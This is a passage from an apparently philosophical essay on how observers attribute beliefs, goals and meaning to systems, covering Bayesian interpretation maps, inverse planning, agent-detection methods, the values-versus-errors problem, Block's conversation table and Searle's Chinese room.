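Earlier work from the same group assumed that we can observe the system's internal state. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) consider a machine whose internal state changes in response to inputs. To interpret it, we choose a model of how some hidden fact produces the inputs, and an *interpretation map* that assigns a belief about this fact to each state. The interpretation is *consistent* if, whenever an input takes the machine from one state to another, the belief assigned to the new state is the one Bayes' rule requires.

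One of their examples is a counter that goes up by one when it receives a plus and down by one when it receives a minus. We can suppose that the inputs come from repeatedly tossing one of two biased coins, one that gives a plus three times out of four and one that gives a minus three times out of four. If the counter starts at 0 with both coins equally likely, every plus multiplies the odds of the plus coin by three and every minus divides them by three. We could just as well suppose that the coins are biased by two to one.

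| Count | Belief in the plus coin, bias 3 to 1 | Belief in the plus coin, bias 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25% | 33% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 67% |
| 2 | 90% | 80% |
| 3 | 96% | 89% |

In the finite case, the condition for a machine with a fixed hidden fact is:

> belief in *h* before × probability of the input if *h* is true = probability of the input before × belief in *h* after

When a plus moves the counter from 1 to 2, the left side for the first set of coins is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. The counter's overall probability for a plus is (0.75 × 0.75) + (0.25 × 0.25) = 0.625, so the right side is 0.625 × 0.9 = 0.5625. If we had assigned a belief of 85% instead of 90% to the count of 2, the two sides would differ and the interpretation would be inconsistent.

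The second set of coins passes the same check, so we can't determine which beliefs the counter has even if we know completely how it works. The beliefs also don't have to be true. If pluses and minuses alternate, the counter moves between 0 and 1, and we can still consistently interpret it as believing that somebody is tossing a coin.

The condition excludes some machines, but perhaps the wrong ones. Suppose a machine has finitely many states, and any input can take it from any state to any other. After an input that has nonzero probability under the machine's current belief, Bayes' rule allows only one new belief, whichever state the machine enters. Since it can enter any state, every state must have the same belief. This holds however unlikely the changes are, because the condition depends only on which changes are possible. Even without noise, a real counter has a highest number. If it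 stays there when another plus arrives, the odds don't triple, so our interpretation no longer meets the condition. Virgo and colleagues suggest that similar conditions should exist for approximate updating, which is what real machines would need.

On the other hand, a tape recorder with unlimited tape that stores every input in order meets the condition easily. We can choose any model of the world and interpret each recorded sequence as the beliefs Bayes' rule would give after those inputs. This interpretation is always consistent, so the recorder qualifies as a perfect reasoner about coins, the weather or anything else, even though all the reasoning takes place in our interpretation map.

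In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) added goals and actions. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which an agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time without seeing the state of the world directly. The machine's output now depends on its internal state. An interpretation is consistent if the machine's assigned beliefs follow Bayes' rule, allowing for the effects of its own actions, and if each output is the best choice given the belief assigned to its current internal state. Biehl and Virgo assume we know the machine's physical workings and ask whether those workings are consistent with beliefs and goals. They contrast this with Dennett's approach of asking whether we predict a system better by treating it as rational.

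To show that such machines exist, they build one from a problem that E. J. Sondik solved in 1978. Its internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of one of two hidden states, and its output changes when this number reaches 0.1188.

Even when a system has outputs, more than one interpretation can fit it. Suppose we connect a lamp to the counter, and it lights whenever the count is 2 or more. We can interpret lighting the lamp as a bet on the plus coin. With the first set of coins, we can suppose the bet wins 1 point or loses 5, so it is worth making only when the belief is above 5/6, which is true at a count of 2 but not at 1. With the second set, we can suppose it wins 1 point or loses 3, so the belief must be above 3/4, which is also true at 2 but not at 1. Both interpretations fit the lamp's behaviour, so looking inside the machine has not separated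 its beliefs from its desires.

### Rocks, walls and counterfactuals

Philosophers had already argued over whether we can interpret a physical object as doing whatever we like. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object carries out every computation that has a finite number of states and no inputs. Suppose a computation runs through the states A, B, A, B, A, B, A in seven minutes. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can define A as the rock's state in minute 1, 3, 5 or 7 and B as its state in minute 2, 4 or 6. The rock then passes through the right states in the right order.

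John Searle made a similar claim in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He thought that a large enough wall contains some pattern of moving molecules with the same structure as the word processor WordStar. He concluded that something is a computer only relative to somebody who interprets it as one.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam had matched the rock to only one run of the computation. A system carries out a computation only if it *would* also have gone through the right states had it started in a different state or received a different input. Searle's wall fails this requirement because nothing we do to it has the effect that pressing a key has in WordStar.

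The formal conditions require the same kind of evidence that Bennett wanted from the monkey. A policy covers even histories that never occur, and a consistent interpretation map has to follow Bayes' rule for every possible input, so we can't choose a map for the counter after watching one run, as Putnam did for the rock.

But Chalmers's reply does not answer the specification theorem. The reply limits which policy we can attribute to a system, and the theorem already assumes that we have described the policy correctly. The stone would lie still whatever happened, so attributing that policy to it gets all the counterfactuals right. We can still choose which world the stone supposedly thinks it lives in and what counts as success there.

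Chalmers also found that counterfactuals were not enough for his purposes, because a system with a few simple extra parts, such as a clock or a record of its past inputs, could still meet the requirement too easily. He therefore required that separate parts of the computation correspond to separate parts of the system, and that these parts affect one another in the right way. A similar requirement on beliefs would exclude the tape recorder, because no part of the tape corresponds to the probability of any one hypothesis. It would not exclude the counter with its lamp, for which we would still have to choose between two sets of beliefs and two sets of desires.

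## Weighing one interpretation against another

When several interpretations fit a system's behaviour, we can ask how probable each of them made that behaviour before we saw it. Suppose we suspect that a small circle on a screen is trying to reach a larger one. We draw eight new layouts of barriers, each with four possible routes, and the circle takes the shortest route every time. If it is an agent that usually picks the best route, we might give the shortest route a probability of 0.9 in each layout. If it moves at random, each route has a probability of 1/4. The agent hypothesis therefore made our eight observations more probable by a factor of

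(0.9 / 0.25)⁸ = 3.6⁸ ≈ 28,000.

After the experiment, someone could also write a table listing the route the circle took in each layout. This table fits perfectly, but it was one of 4⁸ = 65,536 possible tables. If all of them were equally likely beforehand, the right one had a probability of 1/65,536, or (1/4)⁸. The evidence therefore favours the agent hypothesis over the tables by the same 28,000 to 1. The tables also don't help predict the route in a ninth layout, because those that fit the first eight are split equally among the four possible routes for the ninth.

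A rival hypothesis stated in advance is a stronger challenge to the agent hypothesis. For example, the circle might simply keep to the left, again with a probability of 0.9 and with the rest divided equally among the other three routes. We can then apply the leopard test with numbers. If the shortest route was on the left in all eight layouts, the two hypotheses predicted the same thing and the experiment can't separate them. If it was on the left in only four, the other four layouts favour the agent hypothesis by (0.9 / 0.033)⁴, or about 530,000 to 1.

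These factors measure how far we should change our minds, so our final odds also depend on the odds we gave before the experiment. By Bayes' rule, we multiply those earlier odds by the factor. Someone who thought the odds were a million to one against the circle being an agent, rather than moving at random, should still think they are about 35 to 1 against.

### Planning in reverse

Often we take it for granted that somebody has a goal and want to know which one. In 2009 Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum treated this as *inverse planning*. A planner starts with a goal and a map and works out what to do. An observer who knows the map can reverse this by asking how probable the actions would be under each goal:

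> probability of a goal, given the actions ∝ probability of the actions, given the goal × prior probability of the goal

The sign ∝ means that we then scale the results to add up to 1. For example, a woman may be walking to the bakery, the church or the station, and we consider these equally likely. At each junction she can choose among three roads. We assume she takes the best road for her destination with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.05.

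| What we have seen | Bakery | Church | Station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| She takes the road that leads to both the church and the station | 3% | 49% | 49% |
| At the next junction she turns towards the station | 0.3% | 5% | 94% |

If she then turns round and walks to the church, a method that assumes she has only one goal has to treat much of her walk as a mistake. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, credit Baker and colleagues with pointing out that people often change goals on the way, and allow for this in their own method.

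*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) reviews later attempts to infer people's errors along with their goals. Researchers often assume that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, so that small mistakes are more frequent than large ones. But people also make the same mistake repeatedly. If a man on a diet buys a cake whenever he passes the bakery, this assumption leads us to conclude that he planned to. In 2015 Owain Evans and colleagues used Bayesian inference to infer what a person wanted while also identifying whether the person was short-sighted or overvalued immediate rewards. Others have inferred how many moves ahead players of simple economic games were thinking.

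### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues ask whether we should describe a system as having a goal at all. They compare two sets of descriptions. A *device* is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an *agent* is something that pursues a goal in an environment, possibly with some mistakes. If we consider the two sets equally likely beforehand, then

> P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed outputs given the inputs, averaged over all the agents in the set, and D is the same average over the devices. Because D is an average, a device that fits perfectly raises it only slightly if that device is one of a vast number and we had no reason to prefer it to the others.

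They tested this with a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices respond to the last move and to what lies in the next square. This gives 24 situations and 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, ways to assign a move to each. Their agents want to reach one of the balloons by the shortest path, but make mistakes at an unknown rate. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

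| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Headed for the magenta balloon, then for the green one | Agent | About 700 trillion to 1 |
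| Made 100 random moves | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy journey to the blue balloon is better evidence of a goal than the perfect journey to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and most of the moves still brought the triangle closer to it.

Two of these results depend heavily on which descriptions were available. The triangle that changed direction counts as an agent only because the set included agents that switch goals. If the set had included only agents with fixed goals, the same path would have favoured a device by about a trillion to 1. Both descriptions fit the random moves poorly. A model that gave each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would have predicted them about 20 times better than the devices did. A high probability for one description shows that it is better than the other, but both may still be wrong.

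In the general version of the theory, shorter descriptions get more weight. A falling stone is easier to describe by Newton's laws than by a desire to reach the ground, since we would also have to explain why it wants to follow a parabola. For a thermostat, the mechanical and intentional descriptions are about equally short. The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo merely reacts to the board, but a list of its parameters is much longer than "it wants to win at Go".

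This version runs into trouble if a device can be any computer program. Some programs plan, so we can describe every agent as a device by including a planner, which adds a fixed amount to the length of the description. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising programs that take a long time to run. But since this penalty doesn't apply to the time their agents spend planning, almost everything may look like an agent, and to compensate they suggest counting the length of a goal twice. This correction may be sensible, but no observation of the system could justify it.

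### Changing what actions do

A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe. If we look only at what it does, we could describe it as trying to stop the water. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Orseau's method may count such a rock as an agent. They add that mentioning a goal can't shorten the description of a single choice between two options, because that description is already so short. They propose instead that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock fails this test because it wouldn't adapt if somebody widened the pipe.

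In the main example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy and it sometimes slips to the opposite side. An experimenter can change how often the mouse slips and where the cheese tends to be.

| Mouse ends up where it meant to go | Cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Chance of cheese if it chooses right |
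|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 75% | 10% | 70% | 30% |
| 25% | 90% | 70% | 30% |

If the mouse chooses right in the first situation and learns to choose left in the other two, its choice depends on the consequences. Two further changes show the mouse's goal. First, we can hand out the cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Second, we can place the mouse at random, whatever it chooses. If moving the cheese then no longer affects its choice, it was adapting its choice to bring about the result.

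Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure of this kind correctly identifies a system's decisions and goals under some demanding assumptions. The experimenter must be able to make every relevant change, and the agent must notice each change, respond optimally and always break ties the same way. They worked through their examples by hand and did not run the procedure on real animals or machines.

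The assumption that the agent notices a change causes the most trouble in practice. A mouse that keeps going right after the cheese has moved may not be an agent, or it may not have discovered the move. Bennett had the same difficulty with animals that fail to notice an opportunity. Kenton and colleagues deal with it by repeating the situation until the mouse's behaviour settles, but this works only for systems that can learn from repetition or be told about the change.

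The test is stricter than the one for feedback. If somebody rewires a heater to cool the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. Likewise, a torpedo that can correct its course when knocked aside will turn away from its target if we reverse its rudder controls. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with its designers is one, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the heater. They say much the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape a program's behaviour. The program's policy no longer changes after training, so only the training process adapts. We can therefore investigate whose goals a machine serves by finding out which larger system adapts when we change what the machine's outputs do.

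### Degrees of goal-directedness

The intervention test gives a yes or a no. Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure with degrees in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). Roughly, they ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by supposing that it chooses at random:

> average of log₂ (probability of the choice if the system pursues the goal / probability if it chooses at random)

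We assume the circle pursues the goal with whatever level of reliability best predicts its behaviour. If it always takes the shortest of four routes, and the other three are equally bad, the measure approaches 2 bits per choice. If it takes the shortest route nine times out of ten, the measure is about 1.4 bits, and if it chooses a route at random, the measure is 0.

Doubling the value of every outcome doesn't change the measure. It is also zero for anything the system can't influence, so a sunbather gets no credit for making the sun shine. We can avoid crediting a system with the goal of doing exactly what it does by restricting goals to variables other than its actions, such as where it ends up. This excludes many made-up goals that the specification theorem allows, but the observer still decides which variables to include.

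MacDermott and colleagues computed the measure for various policies in small simulated decision problems. As a next step, they hoped to apply it to goals defined over a neural network's internal states, which would take account of more than behaviour.

### Values and errors

All these methods need an assumption about how the system gets from its goals to its actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call this link the *planner*. It includes a person's reasoning and all her biases, so her planner and her values together produce her behaviour. They ask whether we could discover both if we knew what she would do in every situation.

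Suppose Mia always chooses coffee over tea. We would say she prefers coffee and picks what she prefers, but she might instead prefer tea and always pick what she wants least. In general, if a planner *p* with values *R* produces some behaviour, so does the opposite planner −*p*, which treats everything good as bad, with the opposite values −*R*. Likewise, if the circle wanted to stay away from the larger circle and nearly always chose the worst way of doing so, the eight shortest routes would have been just as probable.

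It is natural to answer that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that states the planner and the values. By this measure the double is almost as simple as the original, because reversing both takes only a few extra instructions. They also describe three empty explanations of anybody's behaviour:

| Mia's planner | What she values |
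|---|---|
| Does what Mia does, whatever she values | Nothing |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate value | Doing exactly what Mia does |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate value | Not doing what Mia does |

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of Mia's behaviour is a million bits long. No explanation can be much shorter than this, because a planner and values that produce her behaviour amount to a program for reproducing it. Each of the three empty explanations adds only a few instructions to the million bits, so they are all about as short as possible. A sensible explanation must also specify which of Mia's choices are errors and how large each error is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of Mia would have to include how strongly such an irrelevant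 number affects her, and why it affects her more with chocolate than with wine.

This makes it likely that the sensible explanation is longer, but Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is. They argue that people in different cultures disagree about what is rational, that one person's judgements can change with the order of the questions, and that nobody has yet found a simple way to separate values from errors. Program length also depends on the programming language, and somebody could design one in which a single symbol stands for the correct explanation of Mia. Their argument therefore applies only to "reasonable" languages, which can express a few basic operations briefly. This restriction seems harmless, since ordinary programming languages meet it.

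Even if the sensible explanation of Mia's behaviour turned out to be short, it wouldn't rule out the reversed account, in which she has the opposite values and acts to get what she least wants. Observing other people wouldn't rule it out either, because we could reverse everybody's values and planner at once. Asking Mia wouldn't help, since she might also choose her words to get what she least wants. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help her, because they would bring her tea if they believed the reversed account.

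One could reply that many apparent errors are the best use of limited time and memory, so we could work out Mia's planner from the limits on her thinking. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice. They also object that this approach wrongly assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

A better reply is that people usually agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as reasonable, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation alone. They hope a few such assumptions will be enough to infer the rest from behaviour. Another team, for example, began with a planner that was close to rational and adjusted it to fit a systematically irrational agent. Davidson and Lewis had already built assumptions of this kind into their principles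 of charity and rationalisation. Interpreting Mia as always defeating her own purposes violates Lewis's requirement that her beliefs and desires give her good reasons for what she does. The mathematical result supports Davidson's and Lewis's view that interpretation must include charity from the start.

### What a capable agent must have learned

Inverse planning infers a goal from a system's behaviour and a known environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead infer what an agent's environment is like from its behaviour and the goals we set it.

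Suppose a robot is on a floor with an icy square. When it tries to go north from that square, it succeeds 75% of the time, but we don't know this figure. We give the robot a choice of two ways to complete a task. It can raise its left arm and then succeed in *at most k* of its next 20 attempts to go north, or raise its right arm and then succeed in *more than k*. The chance of more than 14 successes is 62%, and the chance of more than 15 is 41%. A robot that chooses well will therefore raise its right arm when *k* is 14 and its left arm when *k* is 15. We can estimate the probability as 15/20, or 75%, from the point at which it changes arms, without seeing it move on the ice.

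The theorem covers every such probability in the environment, under these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent has at least two possible actions, sees the complete state of the environment and does not choose at random.
- For every goal with up to *n* successive parts, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

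The number *n* is the *depth* of the goals. The robot's task has a depth of 41, one part for the arm and two for each attempt. If P is the true probability of an event, the error in our estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the ice, where P is 0.75, this gives the following limits:

| Depth of goals | Agent's chance of success compared with the best possible | Largest error |
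|---|---|---|
| 41 | Equal | 0.097 |
| 101 | Equal | 0.061 |
| 101 | At least half | 0.087 |
| 1,001 | At least a tenth | 0.061 |

Even an agent that usually fails must have learned a good deal about its environment if it can pursue sufficiently long goals. But it may know little about rare events. If P is 0.01 and the depth is 101, the error can be as large as 0.014, more than the probability itself. Richens and colleagues also prove that we can't recover any of these probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals about its next step.

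Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The researchers still recovered the probabilities with a small average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

The representation theorems let us assign beliefs even to a system that acts at random, but those beliefs needn't have anything to do with its surroundings. This theorem, by contrast, guarantees that a successful agent's policy contains accurate information about its surroundings. But it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan, or that it believes anything. To apply it, we also need to know which goal the agent is pursuing, and in Ada's case we didn't.

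Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or can't see the whole state, and shows that a much smaller set of goals is sufficient. For agents that choose at random, δ has to be below 1/2. If the robot tosses a coin to decide which arm to raise, it has a 50% chance of success whatever *k* is, which is always at least half of the best possible chance. It can therefore reach δ = 1/2 without knowing anything about the ice. The estimates are also less precise for agents that choose at random. With a depth of 101 and δ = 0.1, the largest error for the ice is about 0.11, compared with 0.065 for an agent that doesn't choose at random.

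In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent that can cope with changes in its environment must also know what causes what in it. Suppose a doctor changes her treatments appropriately whenever a disease becomes rarer or somebody finds a cure. By watching how she adapts, we can work out how common the diseases are and which of them cause which. In simulations of simple decisions between two options, Richens and Everitt identified the causes with high accuracy even when the agent often adapted poorly. Their method uses the same evidence as Kenton's test for whether a system is an agent, but uses it to find out what the agent knows.

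### What the observer chooses

Some of the observer's choices matter less as evidence accumulates. The sceptic who gave odds of a million to one against the circle being an agent would reach roughly even odds after eleven layouts, and would favour the agent hypothesis by more than 2,000 to 1 after seventeen. But a sceptic who gave the hypothesis a probability of zero would never change her mind. If two hypotheses predict the same behaviour in every situation, as with Mia and her double, observing behaviour doesn't change the observer's initial odds between them.

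The observer also decides which hypotheses and variables to consider. The triangle that changed goals was classified as a device until Orseau and colleagues included agents that can change goals among their hypotheses. Kenton and colleagues note that if we leave the cheese out of our variables, their procedure will lead us to conclude that the mouse's goal is to be on a particular square. The procedure also counts a person and a robot as a single agent if they share one goal. More data of the same kind would not reveal either mistake, but we could discover the omission of the cheese by moving it.

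The observer decides what counts as part of the system. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) argues that goal-directed behaviour leads from many possible starting points to a few end points, so we can infer little about the start from the end. But the basic laws of physics are reversible and never destroy information, so the information about the start must have gone somewhere else. We see a goal only if we leave that place outside the system.

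Her example is a gas in two connected chambers. A demon guards the door between them and lets molecules pass only from right to left. Wherever the molecules start, they all end up on the left, so the gas considered on its own seems to have the goal of shrinking. If we include the demon, whose memory records where each molecule came from, no information is lost and the apparent goal disappears.

Samengo concludes that observers create agents by choosing boundaries, although she allows that the world also plays a part. The example of the demon and the gas shows that whether we see a goal can depend on the boundary. It doesn't show that all boundaries are equally good, because each one leads to predictions that can fail. If the demon stops working and leaves the door open, an observer who thinks the gas wants to shrink will expect it to stay on the left, but it will spread back into both chambers.

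## Whether the same behaviour can lack the same meaning

Once we have drawn a boundary around a system, we could learn its whole policy without learning what happens between its inputs and outputs, and this may leave something out. The philosopher Ned Block points out, in a text that edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines* reproduces, that the same motions can be a throw or a dance to get rid of ants, depending on their mental cause. With a single movement, we can usually tell which it is by watching what the person does next. But watching would not help if two systems would behave alike in every possible situation and we still suspected that only one of them meant anything by what it did.

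Philosophers have invented several systems that seem to raise this suspicion, and have drawn different conclusions from them:

- Behaviour is fallible evidence of meaning, so a system could pass our tests and mean nothing.
- Meaning requires a certain inner organisation, so it matters how a system produces its behaviour.
- Meaning requires something that no relation supplies, either among the system's parts or between the system and the world.

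Anyone who thinks the evidence for meaning consists of relations can accept that behaviour is fallible evidence, and can also accept the claim about inner organisation. A system's organisation consists of causal relations between its states, which an experimenter can discover by changing one state and seeing what else changes. The claim rules out any theory on which outward behaviour alone determines meaning, but it only adds relations inside the system to the evidence. However, if meaning requires something beyond all relations, two systems could match in every internal and external relation and still differ in meaning, and no experimenter could find out which was which.

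### Block's table of conversations

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being clever. The view avoids the usual objections to behavioural theories. A paralysed woman can't respond, and a spy may pretend to be stupid, but both still have the capacity. People can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how anyone without intelligence could pretend perfectly to have it.

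Block's counterexample is a machine. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which the second person's remarks are all sensible. For consistency, they might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. The argument is then:

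1. The machine can answer sensibly whatever the judge says.
2. It only searches a list and copies out the next line, so it has no thoughts.
3. Therefore the capacity to answer sensibly is not enough for thought, and it matters how a system produces its answers.

If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. But he adds that the machine is unintelligent because its processing is so simple, not because its replies are borrowed. It would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by accident, as Swampman did. Block allows that Martians who processed information very differently from us could still be intelligent, as long as they didn't process it the way this machine does.

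Block's machine resembles a monkey that learns every combination of leopard sign and escape as a separate link. If we changed one stored line so that Aunt Bertha said her dog had died, the machine would still talk about a living dog in every other conversation, whereas a woman who came to believe that her dog had died would answer many other questions differently. An engineer could discover this difference by making the change. The example therefore supports the conclusion about inner organisation and gives us no reason to look for anything beyond relations.

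Behavioural theories have been defended in two ways. First, *Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour instead of its inner processes. This is somewhat plausible because the machine's sentences depend only on other sentences. It can type "It's raining", but rain has never affected what it types. Block can answer by extending the example to a robot. If its sense organs can distinguish only finitely many inputs in a given time, programmers could in principle list a movement for every sequence of sights and sounds. The robot's remarks about rain would then depend on the rain, so we could no longer attribute its lack of intelligence to its behaviour.

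Cameron (2013), in *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines*, instead counts Block's machine as a thinker. She argues that we can discredit the intuition against it, and that a theory that sets no requirements for a system's inner workings makes it easier to explain how we know other minds and avoids prejudice against aliens. But Block's view also avoids that prejudice, because it rules out one mechanism without requiring aliens to have ours.

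### Why nobody could build it

A conversation of 100 words, each drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, could take 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, forms. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If we could store one conversation on each atom, we would run out of atoms once conversations were longer than twenty words. Most of these strings are nonsense, but the machine would still be infeasible if we left out the nonsense or used one of the methods Block suggests for reducing storage.

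| What the machine has to store | Number of entries |
|---|---|
| Every string of 100 words | 10⁴⁰⁰ |
| The same, with a vocabulary of 850 words | 10²⁹³ |
| One reply to each thing the judge might say, if the judge supplies half the words | 10²⁰⁰ |
| Only strings that make sense, if ten words make sense at each point | 10¹⁰⁰ |

Block's own estimate for a full hour, based on 100 sentences of twenty words, is 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

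Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold in every conceivable case. A definition of "triangle" that also covered some four-sided figure would be wrong even if the figure were too large to draw. He adds that the obstacle to building the machine is physical, not psychological. If matter were infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit inside a head, and people in such a world could think just as we do.

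This is a good defence of a conceptual argument, but questions about evidence concern the actual world. In the actual world, a machine that talks sensibly for an hour about whatever we choose cannot be using a complete table, so its conversation is evidence about its internal organisation. Cameron describes a stronger view, on which inner organisation is no part of our concept of thought, but the laws of nature allow only one sort of organisation to produce the behaviour that matters. The numbers don't establish this stronger view, because they rule out the table without showing what the machine uses instead.

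The system could also be using tricks. Block describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words. If someone mentioned her father, the program might ask what else came to mind when she thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program in private. A small table combined with such tricks might fool a judge who asks only ordinary questions.

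Block credits Dennett with suggesting that intelligence be redefined as the capacity to answer sensibly without resources that grow exponentially with the length of the task. Block replies that this is a condition on how the system works inside, which is what he was arguing for. He seems to be right, and the condition also excludes the stored table, which Dennett's demand for varied predictions could not.

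### A body run from Mars

In 1983 Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body without a brain, controlled by radio from a computer on Mars. The computer stores what a typical person would do given any past history and present stimulation, so the body behaves exactly like a person. (The real Mars is at least three light-minutes away, so the body would keep walking into lamp posts.) Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, quotes Peacocke's verdict that the body has no beliefs or desires and is "just a Martian marionette". His argument has the same form as Block's:

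1. The body behaves as a person would in any circumstances.
2. The body has no beliefs or desires.
3. Therefore behaving as a person would is not enough for having beliefs or desires.

The second premise seems obvious, partly because the example combines a stored list with a great distance. Byrne suggests shrinking the computer and putting it inside the skull, which gives us Block's robot. He thinks this should not change our opinion of the body's mental life. We could instead keep the distance and replace the computer with the body's own living brain. Most people would then say that a woman was thinking and that her brain happened to be on Mars. Distance alone therefore doesn't prevent thought, and the question about the stored list remains.

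The distance between the body and the computer makes us ask which system we are interpreting. If we mean the body alone, the radio signals are among its inputs. By sending it different signals, we could make it walk towards a leopard that its eyes had clearly detected, so it fails the leopard test. If we mean the body together with the computer, the signals pass between two parts of one system, and that system avoids leopards. Both descriptions are correct, because they are about different systems. As with Stich's puppets, we can't find out whose beliefs the movements express by predicting them, but we can by interfering with the radio link. That link is a relation, so the example doesn't suggest that meaning needs anything more than relations.

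Block similarly contrasts his machine with an ordinary two-way radio. The radio gives sensible answers because somebody at the other end hears the questions, so we can find the thinker by extending the system's boundary to include that person. Extending the boundary of Block's machine to include its programmers doesn't help, because nothing the judge types reaches them.

Byrne also notes a difficulty for anyone who thinks it matters that the Martians operating the computer have thoughts of their own. An interpreter would have to know whether the Martians were genuine thinkers, and they might themselves be marionettes controlled from Venus. He thinks we can leave the puppeteers out of the example. He adds that if the receiver in the skull matters, we can tell the interpreter about it, so a theory that defines beliefs by what an ideal interpreter would say does not have to be behaviourist.

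### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that a computer can't understand stories just by running the right program. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written programs that answered questions about things a story didn't state. Given a story in which a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, such a program can output "no" when asked whether he ate it.

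Searle imagines sitting in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read. He follows rules in English for matching the symbols by their shape and choosing which ones to hand back. The people outside call one batch a "story", another "questions", and the symbols he hands back "answers". His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger.

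1. A program consists of rules for handling symbols by their shape.
2. Searle could follow any such rules without understanding Chinese.
3. If running the program were enough for understanding Chinese, Searle would understand it.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough for understanding.

The *systems reply* rejects step 3. It holds that Searle is only one part of a system that also contains the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be part of him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this doesn't show that the system wouldn't, because a whole can lack a property that its part has, just as a man with a 300-gram heart doesn't weigh 300 grams. Searle's better objection is that his critics credit the system with understanding only because it runs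 a program that gives the right answers, and whether that is enough is the point in dispute.

However, a test can cover more than the answers. Suppose somebody hands the man who has memorised the rules a note in Chinese saying that the building is on fire. He writes a suitable reply and stays in his chair, while a Chinese speaker would run for the door. For him, the Chinese symbols are connected only to other Chinese symbols, not to fires, hamburgers or doors.

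The *robot reply* adds such connections by putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that it can recognise a hamburger and fetch one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* links this reply to causal theories of reference, like the one that connected the name "Rex" to the dog. Searle answers that he could sit inside the robot and do the computer's job. Some of his symbols would come from the camera and others would move the arms, but he wouldn't know this, so he would understand no more than before.

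As with Peacocke's body, this leaves open which system we are interpreting. The robot could understand Chinese even though Searle doesn't, just as a speaker understands Chinese even though her nerve cells don't. Searle could fairly reply that we have no proof that the robot understands. But the robot would run from fires and fetch hamburgers when asked in Chinese, and we accept that kind of behaviour as evidence that people understand.

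Searle himself treats such behaviour as evidence. If a robot behaved just like a person and we knew nothing else about it, he would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to suppose it had intentional states. He would give up that idea if he learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. He says we credit dogs and monkeys with intentional states because we can't otherwise make sense of what they do and because they are made of similar stuff to us.

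### Intrinsic and borrowed meaning

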